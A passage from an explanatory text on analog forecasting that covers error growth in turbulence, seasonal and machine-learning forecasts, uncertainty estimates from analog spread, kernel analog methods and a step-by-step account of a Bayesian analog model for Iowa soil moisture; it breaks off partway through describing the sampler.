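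Forecasters can find closer analogs by matching less of the atmosphere's state. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology gives the rule of thumb that close analogs are unlikely unless the forecaster studies one variable within a radius of about 1,000 kilometres or reduces the state to about three degrees of freedom. Matching a small region works for short forecasts. Over West Virginia, 15 years of data nearly always contained an analog close enough for a 12-hour forecast to beat persistence. But weather moving at 15 metres a second from outside a circle of 900-kilometre radius reaches its centre in about 17 hours, so the match soon stops being useful.

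Matching a few large patterns suits longer forecasts better because those patterns change slowly. Van den Dool's constructed analogue uses five patterns of global sea temperature over four consecutive three-month periods, according to *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, a page from the climate research institute IRI. That makes 20 numbers for each state, but the effective dimension is probably lower because successive seasons are so alike.

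### Error growth in a wind tunnel

Exponential error growth at a single rate is a simplification. Lorenz calculated that errors in describing thunderstorms double in minutes, while those in describing large storms double in days. If smaller errors grow faster, each further halving of the initial distance extends the forecast by less time than the one before.

Turbulence theory predicts three stages. The squared error $E$ first grows exponentially, then as a power of time, and finally levels off when the two flows have nothing in common. In the middle stage,

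$$E(\tau) \approx C\,(\tau + t_0)^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ do not depend on the initial error. If $\alpha = 1$, the squared error grows by the same amount in each unit of time, and going from an initial distance $r$ to the tolerance $\Delta$ takes $(\Delta^2 - r^2)/C$. An analog at half the tolerance then provides 75% of the longest possible lead time, one at a quarter provides 94%, and a perfect one 100%. Apart from the short exponential stage at the start, no library, however long, could extend the forecast beyond $\Delta^2/C$.

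In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) looked for these stages in wind tunnel measurements from Modane, France. A heated wire recorded the air speed 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds. The largest eddies took about 0.09 seconds to pass, so the record covers more than 10,000 of them. Lorenz's five years of weather contained far fewer independent states, and each state had far more dimensions.

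The procedure was as follows:

1. Build embedding vectors from 3, 10 or 15 consecutive readings.
2. Use the first 419 seconds, about 10 million readings, as the library.
3. Take about 2 million targets from a stretch that begins another 419 seconds later, so that library and targets are independent.
4. For each target, find the $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k=50$ for vectors of length 3 and $k=200$ for the longer ones.
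5. Compute the average squared distance between all pairs of these neighbours, then between their successors at increasing lead times.

Because $k$ is fixed, the initial error is small for targets in dense parts of the library and large for those in sparse parts. This variation lets Granero Belinchon and colleagues compare good analogs with mediocre ones.

All three stages appeared. The exponential stage and the start of the power-law stage fell within about a thousandth of a second, and the error then levelled off at twice the variance of the readings, as expected for unrelated states. The error depended strongly on its initial size at the shortest lead times, but not at all at the longest. Relative error growth was fastest for the best analogs, as Lorenz had expected, but the mediocre ones still reached the maximum error sooner because they started closer to it.

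The fitted exponential growth rate fell as the initial error rose, and $\alpha$ fell from about 0.79 for the best analogs to 0.42 for the worst. In theory, neither should depend on the initial error. Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute the change to selection, because rare, violent gusts have few close neighbours and so make up much of the group with large initial errors. The comparison is therefore partly between calm and violent moments, and it doesn't show how the growth rate would change with a better analog for the same moment. The researchers add that slower exponential growth in rare events is less intuitive than the fall in $\alpha$ and needs further study.

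The single probe makes the power law harder to interpret. Three readings span less than two millimetres of air, while the largest eddies are about two metres long. The successors may differ simply because the wind brings unmatched air past the probe. Granero Belinchon and colleagues allow for the moving air, which changes the expected exponent from 1 to 2/3. With that exponent, though, their formula becomes the standard law for how much the wind differs between two points a given distance apart. The power-law stage may therefore reflect the spatial structure of turbulence as much as the growth of errors.

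In *Relationship between unpredictability and intermittency in shell models of turbulence and experiments*, Frogé, Granero-Belinchón and colleagues (2025) forecast the same wind-tunnel data one reading ahead, using local regression on 70 analogs. The forecasts were worst when the wind changed most abruptly. This is compatible with slower relative growth in rare events, since their analogs start out farther away. They also forecast a simplified model of turbulence that represents 22 sizes of eddy separately. The errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the changes from one step to the next for large eddies, but about as large as those changes for small eddies.

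### Why forecasts months ahead can work

An analog for today's weather is of no use for forecasting the weather months ahead, because the influence of the atmosphere's initial state fades within weeks. Kleeman (2007), in *Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere*, found that predictability in a global atmosphere model declined almost linearly from day 3 to day 25 and then tapered off exponentially between days 30 and 45.

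An analog for the slower ocean can be found. Chen and Van den Dool (1997) describe how to isolate the ocean's influence on the atmosphere by running an atmosphere model twice for 45 years, with different initial weather but identical changes in boundary conditions such as sea temperature. After a while the initial weather no longer matters, and any similarity between the two runs on the same date must come from the boundary conditions. A forecaster who matches ocean patterns replaces the atmosphere's $\lambda$ and $d$ in the formula for lead time with the much smaller values for the slow part of the system.

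Forecasting an average also helps. Suppose the ocean shifts a region's temperature by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and daily weather adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The ocean accounts for 1/17 of the variance on a single day, so even a perfect forecast of its effect would have a correlation of only 0.24 with that day's temperature. If the weather changes every five days, a month contains six independent spells. Averaging over the month divides the weather's variance by six and raises the correlation to 0.52. Averaging over three months raises it to 0.73.

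A seasonal forecast does not predict the order of events within the season. Lorenz (1975) called predictions that ignore the order of atmospheric states altogether "predictions of the second kind", such as an estimate of how doubled carbon dioxide would change the climate. Seasonal forecasts lie between these and weather forecasts because they still depend on the state of the ocean on a particular date.

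### Climate simulations as libraries

Even if the ocean's state has few effective dimensions, a century of observations contains few analogs for any particular state. A climate model can simulate thousands of years. With five effective dimensions, lengthening the record from 94 to 4,000 years reduces the distance to the nearest analog from 0.40 to 0.19 of the typical distance.

Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018), in *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs*, searched simulations from four climate models, between 700 and 4,000 years long. They matched observed anomalies of sea temperature and sea level across the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans to simulated anomalies from the same calendar month, so there was one candidate per simulated year. Sea level indicates how much heat lies below the surface, and leaving it out made the forecasts much worse.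 They averaged the successors of the 15 best analogs from each model with equal weight. Giving closer analogs more weight did not notably improve the forecasts, as expected if the best matches are about equally good.

Forecasters also use the same four models for ordinary seasonal forecasts, starting each model from the observed state and running it forward. In tests on past cases from 1982 onward, at lead times of one to twelve months, the analogs were about as skilful as these forecasts, and more skilful in the eastern equatorial Pacific.

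One reason is that the observed state usually does not lie on the model's own attractor. A model started from that state adjusts abruptly and then drifts toward its own climate, which damages the forecast. A model-analog is already on the attractor, so its successors avoid this adjustment. The drawback is a less accurate starting point. In tests that forecast each simulation from its own other years, the average of the ten best analogs still missed the target by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Forecasts of the equatorial Pacific six months ahead nevertheless had correlations above 0.8. Ding and colleagues explain that the analogs best reproduce the large, slow patterns, which contain most of the predictable signal. El Niño seems to involve few degrees of freedom, with two patterns accounting for more than half the variance in the region.

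Those correlations come from models predicting themselves. When the library follows a different rule from the real ocean, the error formula that Platzer and colleagues derived in their earlier work on local dynamics gains a second term. For a single analog it becomes

$$\text{successor} - \text{outcome} \approx \mathbf{J}\,(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}^*) + \boldsymbol{\delta}_\tau .$$

The first term is the initial mismatch carried forward by $\mathbf{J}$, as before. The new term, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\tau$, is the error that the library's rule would produce over the lead time even from a perfect match. It is the same for every analog, so neither a longer simulation nor more neighbours can reduce it.

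Subtracting each model's long-term average removes a constant bias, such as an ocean that is always too cold. It doesn't correct a model whose El Niños develop too far west, a common fault that Ding and colleagues mention. Combining four models may help if their faults differ. The results above suggest that $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\tau$ is tolerable for the tropical Pacific, where the models have been good enough for routine seasonal forecasts. They are weaker evidence for a variable such as soil moisture in one American state, because the model must also get the ocean's effect on local rainfall right.

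### Machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead

Neither source of skill is strong between two and six weeks ahead, because most of the information in the initial weather has gone and the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a news item of 4 December from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), introduces an experimental machine-learning model for this range. The model moves forward one day at a time instead of six hours, so it needs a quarter as many steps to reach week six and accumulates less error. ECMWF trained it on reconstructions of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, except for 2007 to 2011, which it kept for testing.

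From week two to week six, the model's probabilistic forecasts are as skilful as those of ECMWF's physical model and have much smaller systematic errors. It also predicts the cloud pattern of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels eastward around the globe, about eight days further ahead than ECMWF's model does.

Four decades of training data would be far too short for matching whole states of the atmosphere, though ECMWF does not compare the model with analogs. A network can do more with the same data because it learns how the weather changes from one day to the next and can apply this to combinations absent from its training data, whereas an analog forecast can only replay a sequence that has already occurred. For forecasts of a few weeks, analogs now have strong competition from machine learning as well as physics. They are more competitive for the tropical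 Pacific over several months, where a few slow patterns dominate. Landsberg and colleagues aim to extend analogs into the difficult range by using learned masks to match only what matters for the forecast.

### A library from a changing climate

The term $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\tau$ also applies when the record is real but the climate has since changed. Suppose a lake has warmed by 0.02 degrees a year. A July average of 20 degrees, normal today, was one degree above normal 50 years ago and may have come with unusual winds and rainfall. If the forecaster matches raw temperatures, an unusually warm month in the old record becomes an analog for an ordinary month today.

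The usual remedy is to remove the trend before searching for analogs. Landsberg and colleagues had 100 simulations of the same period with the same greenhouse gases, so they could average them to estimate the effect of climate change and subtract it from each. The real world has only one history, so for real data they fitted a cubic curve to the values from 1940 to 2024 for each place and calendar month and subtracted that. Such a curve can also remove slow natural swings that would have helped the forecast. And when the target is a month in 1980, the curve uses decades of data that didn't exist yet.

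The simulations that Ding and colleagues searched have no trend, because each holds greenhouse gases at the level of a single year between 1850 and 2000. The observations include warming over the test period, and subtracting their 1982–2009 averages leaves that warming in the targets.

Removing a trend from the averages assumes that everything else has stayed the same. If a warmer Pacific now affects Iowa's rainfall differently, an old analog can match today's anomalies perfectly and still have the wrong successor. The forecast's intervals may then be wrong too.

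A simple precaution is to search only recent years. In a system with twelve effective dimensions, cutting the library from 94 years to 30 increases the distance to the nearest analog by only about 10%, compared with 46% in three dimensions. The shorter library does more harm when the forecast averages several analogs. Ten neighbours make up a third of a 30-year library, compared with about a tenth of a 94-year one, so their mean will be closer to the long-term average whatever the target.

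## Uncertainty from the spread of the analogs

The successors of the analogs also give a first idea of how wrong a forecast might be. If past states like the present one all led to much the same outcome, the next outcome will probably be similar. If they led to very different ones, the forecast is uncertain. To put a number on this, the forecaster uses the analogs' weights as the probabilities of their successors. The variance of the successors is then

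$$s^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y})^2,$$

and its square root, the standard deviation, serves as an error bar.

The three analogs from the earlier example, at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, have successors 1.0, 1.4 and −0.6. Gaussian kernel weights with a bandwidth of 0.05 give a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The most distant analog has only 7% of the weight but contributes nearly four fifths of the variance.

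Forecasters often draw a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean, which would contain about 95% of a normal distribution. Here the band runs from 0.05 to 2.00. It excludes −0.6, one of the three observed successors, and includes values well above 1.4, the largest successor. The forecaster can instead use the weights as probabilities: 58% for 1.0, 35% for 1.4 and 7% for −0.6. This preserves the asymmetry, but three values represent the range of possible outcomes very coarsely.

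### Searching past forecasts instead of past weather

For the next day or two, a physical weather model is usually a better guide than an analog of today's weather, but a single run of the model gives no indication of its own error. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, used analogs to estimate that error. Their library consists of the model's past forecasts, and the method works separately for each place and lead time:

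1. Take the model's current forecast of a few features, such as the wind at one station 24 hours ahead.
2. Find the past forecasts from the same model, for the same station and lead time, with the most similar values.
3. Look up what the station recorded at the times those forecasts were for.
4. Use these observations as the predictive distribution.

Suppose the model predicts a wind of 8 metres a second. On the five past occasions when it predicted about 8, the station recorded 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6.6, which corrects the model's tendency to predict too much wind, and the five values show how much its errors vary. The Hong Kong rainfall system instead compares a forecast map with actual past weather. The spread of its analogs shows how much rainfall varies under a given weather pattern, but not how often the model predicts the wrong pattern.

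Delle Monache and colleagues tested the analog ensemble on wind and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations across the United States, from late April to the end of July 2011. The forecasts came from a Canadian model, and the library covered only 12 to 15 months. A library this short can be enough because each search matches only a few numbers at one place. The analog ensemble was at least as skilful as a statistically corrected ensemble of 21 physical forecasts, and it took less computing to run. Its spread also changed with the weather, as the model's errors did. The test period did not include winter storms.

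Space-weather forecasters also use the name "analog ensemble" for a method that searches past observations. The solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, can disturb the Earth's magnetic field when it changes. In *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted the wind's velocity and magnetic field from spacecraft measurements taken every 24 seconds between 2004 and 2009. For each of 200 target times, they matched the last eight readings (192 seconds) against the record and averaged what followed the 30 best analogs.

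The analogs were most useful at intermediate range, where persistence has begun to fail and climatology is not yet hard to beat. At the best range for each quantity, the average of the analogs beat persistence on 58% to 66% of the targets, and beat climatology on the same share. The share was 66% for wind speed, with errors averaged over the next 4.4 days, and 63% for the north–south part of the magnetic field, with errors averaged over about four hours.

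These shares include even narrow wins. For the north–south field, the median error was 0.918 times the root-mean-square size of the outcome, while a constant forecast of zero would score 1. The test was also easier than real forecasting because the library included data from after the target time. Simon and colleagues describe excluding only the target's own 192 seconds, so an analog from a few minutes earlier or later could be followed by nearly the same outcome.

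Averaging the 30 successors made the predicted wind too smooth. For north–south field fluctuations lasting about 100 seconds, the average kept only a third of the real amplitude. Each successor fluctuates realistically, but the fluctuations are out of step and cancel when averaged. Simon and colleagues therefore built a series that has the timing of the average and, at each frequency, the typical amplitude of the individual successors. This raised the amplitude to about 62% of the real one, but it also raised the error from 0.918 to 0.963. These scores apply to a single series made from the ensemble, so they do not show whether the range of the 30 successors contained the outcome as often as it should.

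### What the forecast approaches as the record grows

A longer record makes the spread a better estimate, but it cannot always make the spread smaller. Alexander and Giannakis (2019), in *Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques*, worked out the limit for kernel analog forecasting, the approach behind the kernel ensembles that Zhao and Giannakis tried on the North Pacific. The forecast approaches the conditional mean,

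$$Z_\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y_{t+\tau} \mid x_t = x\,],$$

which is the average future of all the states that look the same to the forecaster. No other forecast based on $x$ alone has a smaller expected squared error. The variance of those futures around their mean is the conditional variance, and it measures the uncertainty that remains.

In the tide example, either a 2 or a 0 can follow a 1. The conditional mean and variance after a 1 are both 1, however long the record is. If the forecaster also uses the previous reading, the conditional variance falls to zero.

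This kind of uncertainty does not always grow with lead time. Alexander and Giannakis give the example of a point moving steadily around a circle. The forecaster sees only its horizontal position, $x$, and has to predict its vertical position. If the radius is 1 and the point turns through an angle $a$ during the lead time, then

$$\text{conditional mean} = x \sin a, \qquad \text{conditional variance} = (1-x^2)\cos^2 a .$$

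At a lead time of zero, the point could be in the upper or lower half of the circle, so the variance is greatest. After a quarter turn, the vertical position equals the horizontal position the forecaster saw at the start, so the forecast is exact.

To approach the conditional mean, the method represents the future as a sum of patterns over the library:

1. Compute the kernel $k(x_i, x_j)$ for every pair of the $N$ library states, and divide the resulting matrix by $N$.
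2. Find the matrix's leading $\ell$ eigenvectors $\phi_j$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. Each eigenvector gives every library state a number. In the first few, these numbers change slowly from one state to its neighbours, and later ones vary over shorter distances.
3. Scale each eigenvector so that its squared entries average 1, then measure how closely the successors follow it: $c_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi_j(x_i)\,y_{i+\tau}$.
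4. Extend each eigenvector to the target: $\phi_j(x^*) = \frac{1}{N\lambda_j}\sum_i k(x^*, x_i)\,\phi_j(x_i)$.
5. Issue the forecast $f_\tau(x^*) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} c_j\,\phi_j(x^*)$.

Using too few eigenvectors makes the forecast too smooth, and using too many makes it fit chance features of the record. In the circle example, with 1,000 library states and a turn of 1.5 radians, the mean squared difference from the true conditional mean was about 0.2 with one eigenvector and 0.0002 with 20. With still more eigenvectors, the error rose again to about 0.01.

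The proof of convergence lets the size of the library grow without limit first, and then the number of eigenvectors. It assumes that the system's long-run statistics stay the same, which they don't in a warming climate. It also assumes that the system's states remain within bounds, that the dynamics and the measurements are continuous, and that the kernel can represent fine detail, as a Gaussian kernel can. Finally, it assumes that averages over the record approach averages over all the states the system visits, which is generally true of ergodic systems (Berry, Giannakis and Harlim, 2020, *Bridging data science and dynamical systems theory*).

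Unlike Takens' theorem, this result does not require the observations to determine the full state. Missing variables raise the conditional variance, but the forecast still approaches the best one possible from the observed variables. The result does not establish how fast the forecast converges, so it offers no guarantee for a library of 94 Novembers.

To estimate the conditional variance, the forecaster calculates the squared error $(y_{i+\tau} - f_\tau(x_i))^2$ for each library state, then applies the same forecasting procedure to these errors to predict the squared error at the target. Unlike the simple weighted variance, this estimate compares each successor with the forecast for its own analog, so predictable differences between the analogs do not widen the error bar. The same procedure gives the probability of exceeding a threshold if each successor is replaced with 1 when it exceeds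 the threshold and 0 when it does not.

Some of the weights in this procedure can be negative, so the estimated variance can also be negative. Alexander and Giannakis take its absolute value, but the resulting error bar isn't meaningful. The squared errors also tend to be too small because they come from the data used to fit the forecast.

These faults had little effect in a test on Lorenz's three equations, with 64,000 library states and 64,000 test states. The root-mean-square estimated error closely matched the root-mean-square actual error, whether the forecasts used all three variables or only the first. With only the first, errors in the other two were never much below 40% of a standard deviation, even at a lead time of zero. But the match is an average over all test states, so the error bars could still be too wide for some states and too narrow for others.

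### Comparing the band with 10,000 simulated futures

Only one future normally occurs from each starting point, so nobody can observe the conditional variance directly. Burov, Giannakis and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Analog Forecasting*, used a system whose futures they could simulate repeatedly. A single variable drifts towards one of two resting points, −1 and 1, while an outside force pushes it around:

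$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + F(t).$$

The force $F$ comes from Lorenz's three equations, which run so fast that they affect $x$ almost as random noise would. The forecaster sees only $x$. The library had 40,000 values, recorded every 0.05 time units.

Burov and colleagues started a forecast at $x=-1.10$ and compared its mean and two-standard-deviation band with those of 10,000 simulated paths from the same point. The simulations used true random noise in place of $F$. The means and bands agreed very well at every lead time. The forecast did not follow any individual path but gradually settled at the long-term mean of 0. When a forecast started at 0, midway between the resting points, the band widened faster because small pushes there determine which way $x$ goes.

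Even a correct mean and variance can be misleading for this system. In the long run, $x$ is near −1 or 1 most of the time, so the predicted mean of 0 is less likely than values near either resting point. The band covers both resting points but does not show the gap between them.

Burov and colleagues then slowed $F$ down until it changed about as slowly as $x$. The present value of $x$ was no longer enough even for short forecasts, and the band widened almost immediately. When they added $F$ to the observations, forecasts were accurate for about three time units.

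They also tried a version of Lorenz-96 with nine slow variables and 72 fast ones, and matched only the slow ones. When the slow variables moved periodically, the forecast was nearly perfect for 350 time units and the band stayed narrow. When they moved chaotically, the forecast followed the true path for about one time unit before the band widened rapidly.

Burov and colleagues conclude that the two-standard-deviation bands reliably contained the truth in every case. But in the Lorenz-96 tests they compared each band with a single true path, which is weaker evidence than comparing it with 10,000 simulations. Two standard deviations contain about 95% of a normal distribution and at least 75% of any distribution, so a correct band can sometimes miss the truth, and a band that never does may be too wide.

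### Resampling whole trajectories

Separate error bars for each month do not show how the months depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster has two equally good analogs, one followed by two wet months and the other by two dry months. Each month then has a 50% chance of being dry. Treating the months as independent gives a 25% chance of two dry months, but choosing one analog at random and using the whole sequence that followed it gives 50%. Each sequence drawn this way also really occurred, so it lacks the unnatural smoothness of the averaged solar wind.

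Vercellino (2026), in *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories*, applies this idea to several series at once, such as the prices of different assets. The method, CRAFT for short, has five main steps:

1. Describe each past date by the percentage changes leading up to it and the percentage changes that followed, over one step, two steps and so on.
2. Sort the changes leading up to each date into recurring types, called regimes, and sort the changes that followed into regimes of their own.
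3. Count how often each regime before a date led to each regime after it.
4. Give each past date a weight based on the similarity of its past to the present and on how often its kind of future has followed the present regime.
5. Draw complete futures with these weights, and apply their percentage changes to today's values.

All the series in a draw come from the same date, so the forecast keeps the dependence between series as well as between lead times. In the simplest version, the weight of past date $t$ is proportional to

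$$\hat{p}\,(\text{regime after } t \mid \text{present regime}) \times K(t),$$

where $K(t)$ is a Gaussian kernel weight for the similarity of the two pasts.

The first factor can make rare outcomes seem too unlikely. Suppose ten past dates are in the present regime and equally similar to today. Eight were followed by calm markets and two by a crash. Plain analog forecasting gives a crash a probability of 20%. CRAFT gives each date followed by calm a relative weight of 0.8 and each date followed by a crash a weight of 0.2, which lowers the probability of a crash to about 6%. The rarity of crashes is counted twice, because fewer dates were followed by a crash and each of those dates also gets less weight.

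Vercellino tested CRAFT on 240 simulated observations of three assets that switched between three regimes. Forecasts five steps ahead from 18 dates gave 54 outcomes. In the table, the continuous ranked probability score measures how far the predicted distribution was from the outcome, and the last column shows the error in the predicted correlations between assets. Lower values are better for both.

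| Method | Ranked probability score | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, equal weights | 0.02285 | 50 of 54 | 0.156 |
| Plain analogs | 0.02330 | 48 of 54 | 0.183 |
| CRAFT | 0.02378 | 49 of 54 | 0.131 |

The method that ignores the present had the best ranked probability score. Vercellino found no significant difference between CRAFT and plain analogs on any of the five scores tested, and the intervals differ by only one or two outcomes. CRAFT had the smallest correlation error, but this could easily be chance. CRAFT's effective number of analogs averaged 161, while a typical forecast had only about 160 past dates to draw from. The weights must therefore have been almost equal, so the benchmark hardly tests how CRAFT chooses analogs.

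CRAFT applies past changes to new values, so it can predict a record price but not a five-step fall larger than any in the library.

### What the spread leaves out

With few analogs, the weighted variance is too small even if every match is perfect. Suppose the successors are independent draws from the correct distribution, which has variance $\sigma^2$. On average the weighted variance is only $\sigma^2(1-\sum w_i^2)$, because it measures distances from a mean calculated from the same successors. The forecast's expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1+\sum w_i^2)$, because that mean is uncertain too. Correcting for both effects multiplies the variance by

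$$\frac{1+\sum w_i^2}{1-\sum w_i^2}.$$

In the three-analog example, this raises the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.80. With 30 equally weighted analogs, it raises it by only 3%.

Using the full range of the successors as the interval doesn't solve the problem. If the outcome and $m$ successors are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the outcome falls outside their range with probability $2/(m+1)$. This is 50% for three analogs, 18% for ten and 5% for 39. Using 39 analogs would mean using about 40% of the years in the Iowa soil-moisture record.

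Analogs are also often not independent. In one example that Simon and colleagues examined, most of the 500 analogs were slightly shifted copies of better-ranked ones. With one reading every 24 seconds, 30 consecutive analogs cover 12 minutes and may all belong to the same gust. Their successors will agree closely, but that is not evidence that the forecast is accurate. Requiring a minimum gap between analogs reduces the problem.

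The spread also measures how much the analogs differ from one another, not how much they differ from the target. In the earlier example of a system that doubles, all three analogs lay above the target of 1.0, and the forecast was 0.51 too high. The successors' standard deviation is 0.16, so the error is more than three times the error bar. The spread can also overstate the error when analogs surround the target. Equally weighted analogs at 0.8 and 1.2 have successors of 1.6 and 2.4, so the mean is right but the standard deviation is 0.4. Kernel analog forecasting can avoid this overstatement by comparing each successor with the forecast made for it, but a systematic error in the forecast at the target can remain.

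Finally, the spread depends on settings the forecaster chooses. For the same three successors, the standard deviation is 0.03 with a bandwidth of 0.005 and 0.85 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.05, using only the two nearest analogs lowers the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.19. The embedding also matters, as the lake example showed. An error bar calculated with one set of choices leaves out this variation, so McDermott and Wikle treat the settings as unknowns and average over them.

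## The Bayesian analog model, step by step

McDermott and Wikle published their Bayesian analog model in the journal *Environmetrics* in 2016. It has four unknowns: the number of neighbours $m$, the embedding length $q$, the bandwidth $\theta_1$ and an error variance $\sigma^2$. The model starts with a prior for each unknown, updates it using the record, and averages the forecast over the values that remain plausible. The Iowa application forecasts soil moisture in mid-May, using a separate model with its own four unknowns for each of nine districts.

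### The forecasting equation

Let $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t$ hold the five pattern coefficients that describe a district's soil moisture at time $t$, and let $\mathbf{B}_t$ be the embedding matrix of sea temperatures. The model is

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{t+\tau} = \sum_{\ell < t} w(\mathbf{B}_t, \mathbf{B}_\ell)\,\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{\ell+\tau} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{t+\tau}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{t+\tau} \sim N(\mathbf{0}, \sigma^2\mathbf{I}).$$

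The sum is an ordinary kernel forecast. It gives normalised Gaussian weights to the $m$ past matrices nearest to the target by Procrustes distance, and zero weight to all others. The error term is new. Each coefficient differs from its forecast by an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. With this term, one can calculate how probable the past record is under any choice of settings, which Bayesian updating requires.

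In the three-analog example, the distances were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the successors were 1.0, 1.4 and −0.6. If $\theta_1 = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the predictive distribution is normal with a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the spread of the three successors, because the model estimates $\sigma^2$ from its forecast errors in other years. If all three successors had been 1.03, the predictive distribution would have been the same.

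### What the priors favour

The four priors are

$$m \sim \text{Uniform}\{1,\dots,15\}, \quad q \sim \text{Uniform}\{2,\dots,24\}, \quad \theta_1 \sim \text{IG}(2,1), \quad \sigma^2 \sim \text{IG}(0.001,0.001).$$

IG stands for the inverse-gamma distribution, a common prior for variances. For a positive quantity $x$, the density of IG$(a,b)$ is proportional to $x^{-(a+1)}e^{-b/x}$.

McDermott and Wikle use at most 15 neighbours, to limit the bias from distant analogs and because searching a wider range took more computing time than it seemed to be worth. They give each number of neighbours from 1 to 15 the same prior probability, so the prior probability of using a single analog is 7%, and that of using ten or more is 40%.

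The prior on $q$ is uniform over lengths from two months to two years, the span of sea temperatures the model matches. Just over half of the 23 possible lengths are longer than a year, so long histories as a group get more prior probability than short ones, even though lengths of 23 and 24 months, for example, will usually select almost the same analogs.

The bandwidth prior peaks at 1/3 and puts 74% of its probability below 1. McDermott and Wikle wanted to favour small values because they scale the distances to lie between 0 and 1, and any bandwidth well above 1 then gives nearly equal weights. They call the prior weakly informative, which is true for large bandwidths, but it nearly rules out very small ones because the factor $e^{-1/\theta_1}$ shrinks extremely fast near zero. The prior probability of a bandwidth below 0.1 is about one in 2,000, and below 0.05 it is about four in 100 million.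 The record would have to be about 80,000 times as probable under a bandwidth of 0.05 as under 1/3 to make the two equally plausible.

In the three-analog example, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives weights of 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07, while 1/3 gives 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The prior therefore pushes the model towards weighting its neighbours almost equally. In their later model for counts, McDermott and colleagues used a bandwidth prior with a mean of 0.1, which puts about 40% of its probability below 0.05.

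The prior on $\sigma^2$ is close to flat on a logarithmic scale, so a variance between 0.1 and 0.2 is about as plausible as one between 10 and 20. The prior carries as much information as 0.002 observed errors, so in practice the record alone determines $\sigma^2$.

### Leaving out one year at a time

McDermott and Wikle train the model on the 37 Mays from 1965 to 2001. The model forecasts each of these years from the other years back to 1915. They start the training late enough for every target year to have a full 24-month history, so they evaluate all embedding lengths on the same years.

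The library must exclude the target because the target is its own best match. If it were included, its distance would be zero, and with $m=1$ the forecast would be perfect, so the model would estimate zero error for single analogs. *Bayesian bandwidth estimation for a nonparametric functional regression model* (2014) leaves one point out of a related kernel estimate for a similar reason, to keep the bandwidth from going to zero.

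The posterior is proportional to the priors multiplied by the probability of each training year given the others:

$$p(m,q,\theta_1,\sigma^2 \mid \text{data}) \propto p(m)\,p(q)\,p(\theta_1)\,p(\sigma^2)\prod_{t} p(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t \mid \text{other years}, m,q,\theta_1,\sigma^2).$$

With 37 years and five coefficients, there are 185 forecast errors. Let $S$ be the sum of their squares, which depends on $m$, $q$ and $\theta_1$. Because the errors are normal, the product equals

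$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-185/2}\,e^{-S/2\sigma^2}.$$

The record thus judges the settings by $S$ alone. This is the same number that forecasters minimise in leave-one-out cross-validation, an ordinary way to choose settings. The difference is that the Bayesian model keeps the runners-up, with probabilities that depend on how far behind they are. Integrating over $\sigma^2$ gives those probabilities directly:

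$$p(m,q,\theta_1 \mid \text{data}) \propto \theta_1^{-3}e^{-1/\theta_1}\,\left(0.001 + \tfrac{S}{2}\right)^{-92.501}.$$

The large exponent makes the posterior very selective. If two settings have the same bandwidth, the one with the lower $S$ is 2.5 times as probable when its $S$ is 1% lower, and about 115 times as probable when it is 5% lower. Yet a difference of a few per cent between two cross-validation scores can easily be due to chance. *A Bayesian reassessment of nearest-neighbour classification* (Cucala, Marin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which ten different numbers of neighbours between 17 and 54 tied for the lowest leave-one-out error on a standard set of 250 points in two classes.

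The library also contains soil moisture from the middle of April, on the grounds that April and May have similar spatial patterns. The formula removes only the target period, so if April and May count as separate periods, the model can use April 1980 to forecast May 1980. A forecaster working six months ahead would not have that April data. April's ocean history is nearly the same as May's, so April would often rank as a close analog. This leak may not have made the training errors look much better, though, because in the seven test years April's anomaly was a worse forecast of May's than the long-term average in all nine districts.

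### The sampler

McDermott and Wikle explore the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible settings and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, Metropolis-within-Gibbs, changes one unknown at a time. They call it standard and do not list its steps. The version below fits their model, using moves taken from two similar models. The moves for $m$ come from Cucala and colleagues, and those for $\theta_1$ and $\sigma^2$ come from *Projecting Flood-Inducing Precipitation with a Bayesian Analogue Model* (Bopp, Shaby and colleagues, 2019).

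1. Start with any permitted values of $m$, $q$, $\theta_1$ and $\sigma^2$.
2. Propose a new $m$ up to three steps above or below the current one, and reject it if it falls outside 1 to 15. Otherwise repeat the leave-one-out forecasts with the new $m$ and compute the new $S$. If $S$ has fallen, accept the proposal. If it has risen, accept with probability $e^{(S_{\text{old}}-S_{\text{new}})/2\sigma^2}$, and otherwise keep the old $m$.
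3. Do the same for $q$, within 2 to 24.
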